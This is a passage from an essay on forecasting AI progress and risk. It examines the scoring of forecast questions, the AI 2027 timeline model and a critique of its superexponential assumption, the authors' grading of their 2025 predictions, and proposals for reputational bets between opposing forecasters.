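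The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how far the forecaster expects the forecast to move on average. The question about a worm emulation by 2035 has a 40% chance of raising the forecast by 25 percentage points and a 60% chance of lowering it by 17, for an average movement of 20 points. Suppose instead that the signpost were a mouse emulation by 2035, and that this had a 2% chance of happening if the human forecast is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false. Success would raise a 50% forecast to 95%, but it is so unlikely that the average movement is only about one point.

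McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

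Even so, the scores were low. On a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, the best one, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. A popular question about brain emulation scored 0.23%. The forecasters were judging its relevance to extinction by AI, so the low score doesn't show that brain emulation is a poor signpost for uploading. If these estimates are right, even a well-chosen question leaves nearly all of the original uncertainty.

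The sample was very small, and every superforecaster in it was relatively sceptical about the risk. The scores also measure how far people *expect* to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether they do. The real changes could be larger than the scores imply, because imagining a surprising event usually changes people's minds less than living through it. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the forecasts of Trump's nomination.

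### AI 2027 and its model

*AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has already been through much of this testing in public. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming and become superintelligent during 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They knew that adding detail made it less likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth having. When they began writing, the story's overall timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

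The story came with a computer model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes 80% of the time.

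1. Start with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, doubling in about 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, chose 1.5 months. Lifland chose 10 years, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work.
3. Give a 40% chance to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
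4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap, and shorten everything to allow for AI speeding up its own development.
5. Draw most of the inputs at random from wide ranges and repeat many times.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of the code. The most serious finding, in titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concerned the third step. If each doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take

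4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, regardless of where it starts or how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do.

The following times leave out the last adjustments for cost and faster research. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of working time takes about 10 doublings, and reaching 10 years takes about 16.

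| Reduction at each doubling | Months to 1.5-month tasks | Months to 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 72 |
| 5% | 36 | 50 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

This is sensitivity analysis, and it shows which input most affected the forecast. With a 10% reduction, the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about the necessary horizon changes the forecast by only eight months. Choosing between no reduction and 10% changes it by 16 to 35 months. Yet the original model fixed the reduction at 10% every time it used that curve. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

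titotal also ran the adjustment for faster research backwards, as a kind of hindcast. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%.

The authors preferred their second method, which began by forecasting when AI would match the best human on a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. In the write-up they fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves. Lifland said the curve had only informed those estimates. Later stages added estimates for the gaps between RE-Bench and real work, and nobody could check these estimates against data.

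### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied within a day. He agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's typical path, dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He had already revised the model to use a range in place of the 10%. The revised model's median dates were 2029 and 2030, and it still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. A fuller reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejects most of the criticisms.

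Lifland and titotal disagree mainly about what to do when there isn't enough data. titotal wants a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good record of matching past data, and thinks this one has neither. With only 11 data points, a curve that reaches infinity by 2030 fits almost as well as one that reaches a few months by then. Lifland thinks leaving out an important factor is worse than guessing its size, and called the model the "least bad" one available.

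I think titotal is right that choosing the curve was a judgement about the future, and that the simulation made this judgement look like a result. But Lifland has a fair answer to titotal's advice to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Nobody can hedge against everything, so a planner still needs some idea of whether the chance of superhuman coders by 2030 is 2% or 30%, and titotal gives no figure. Lifland also said that removing the superexponential assumption while keeping the rest of the model would leave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. On that estimate, they disagree about how likely a serious possibility is, although the model's remaining assumptions are also open to dispute.

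### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
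| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, giving each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Both figures are defensible, but they prefer the lower one because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses.

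The choice of baseline matters as much as the average. METR's measurements of coding horizons had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Anyone judging the forecast by the graph would have called it about 50% too fast, even though the measurements closely matched the model's own path.

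The grade for how much AI speeds up research was especially low, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts, who appears to be one of them, explained that they had changed their minds more about the level than the rate of progress. The commenter added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story's forecast.

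They moved their forecasts later during 2025 and released a new forecasting model that December. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Later in 2026 they added the methods based on revenue and programmers' productivity, which made the forecast less dependent on one curve. Anyone judging their record therefore has to separate the 2025 forecast from the later ones.

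### What a grade can confirm

The grading is good evidence that *AI 2027* described 2025 fairly well but predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. It can't show whether the most important part of the story is right, because that part hadn't begun. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research until progress becomes explosive, and a world where this happens in 2028 could look the same in 2025 as one where progress stalls. An observation that is equally likely in both worlds doesn't change their relative odds.

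Converting a pace into a date also requires an assumption about how much growth in computing and staff will slow. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect a slowdown, and allowing for it moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. No prediction about 2025 tested how large the slowdown will be.

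A similar problem affects benchmark forecasts in general. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. A sceptic might have a later date because they expect slower benchmark progress, or for another reason, such as thinking that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. High scores would be evidence against the first kind of sceptic but hardly against the second. Before using a benchmark result to test a forecast, a forecaster should find out which kind of sceptic it is meant to persuade.

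### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

If people who forecast the next three years well also forecast the next fifty well, we could choose whom to trust without waiting fifty years. We have little evidence on whether they do. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and almost no study has followed the same forecasters for decades.

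The long study by Tetlock and colleagues gives limited support to the idea that short-range accuracy indicates long-range accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with time on borders and secession, where specialists had no advantage even at short range, than on nuclear proliferation. But this comparison between two topics doesn't show that the individuals who did best after five years also did best after 25.

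In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about both the next few years and the rest of the century. They worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses how the superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than the experts, and how months of argument did little to close the gap. The institute later scored the questions that had resolved by 2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated progress in AI. Their short-range record therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. The shared error is a reason to expect faster AI progress than either group did, but how dangerous AI is remains a separate question.

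Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for waiting. Forecasters earn points for predicting what other forecasters will conclude about a question that nobody can settle yet, which gives them a reason to study arguments they dislike. But this can't correct an error that everyone shares, and a group whose members all underestimated AI would have scored well.

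### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The institute then held a more structured debate between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, to find the sources of their disagreement. The two sides remained far apart. *AI 2027* and most public arguments about AI concentrate on new capabilities and economic effects, but *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that few questions of that kind seemed likely to change many minds. The most informative questions also differed between the groups, and an answer that would change one group's views would often not change the other's. The worried group's questions were mainly about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were mainly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

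Debate that doesn't end in agreement can still be useful if it produces a test. Tetlock and colleagues propose adversarial collaborations in which opposing schools negotiate "reputational bets". Each side states in advance the probability it gives an observation, and both agree how much the result should change an onlooker's trust in them. If an optimist about uploading puts the chance of a worm emulation by 2035 at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 20%, an onlooker who trusted them equally should favour the optimist by three to one after a success and the sceptic by two to one after a failure. The bet requires an observation on which the two sides disagree, and the institute's experience suggests that one may be hard to find.

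Testing also requires both sides to honour the result. Tetlock and colleagues suggest scorecards named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished theories that predict new facts from theories whose defenders keep adding excuses for failed predictions. Before they know the outcome, both sides would record which excuses they will accept. They would also word the question so that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what they meant. If somebody emulates a worm in 2034 and the sceptic replies that worms were always too simple to matter, the scorecard will show whether the sceptic recorded that view in 2026.
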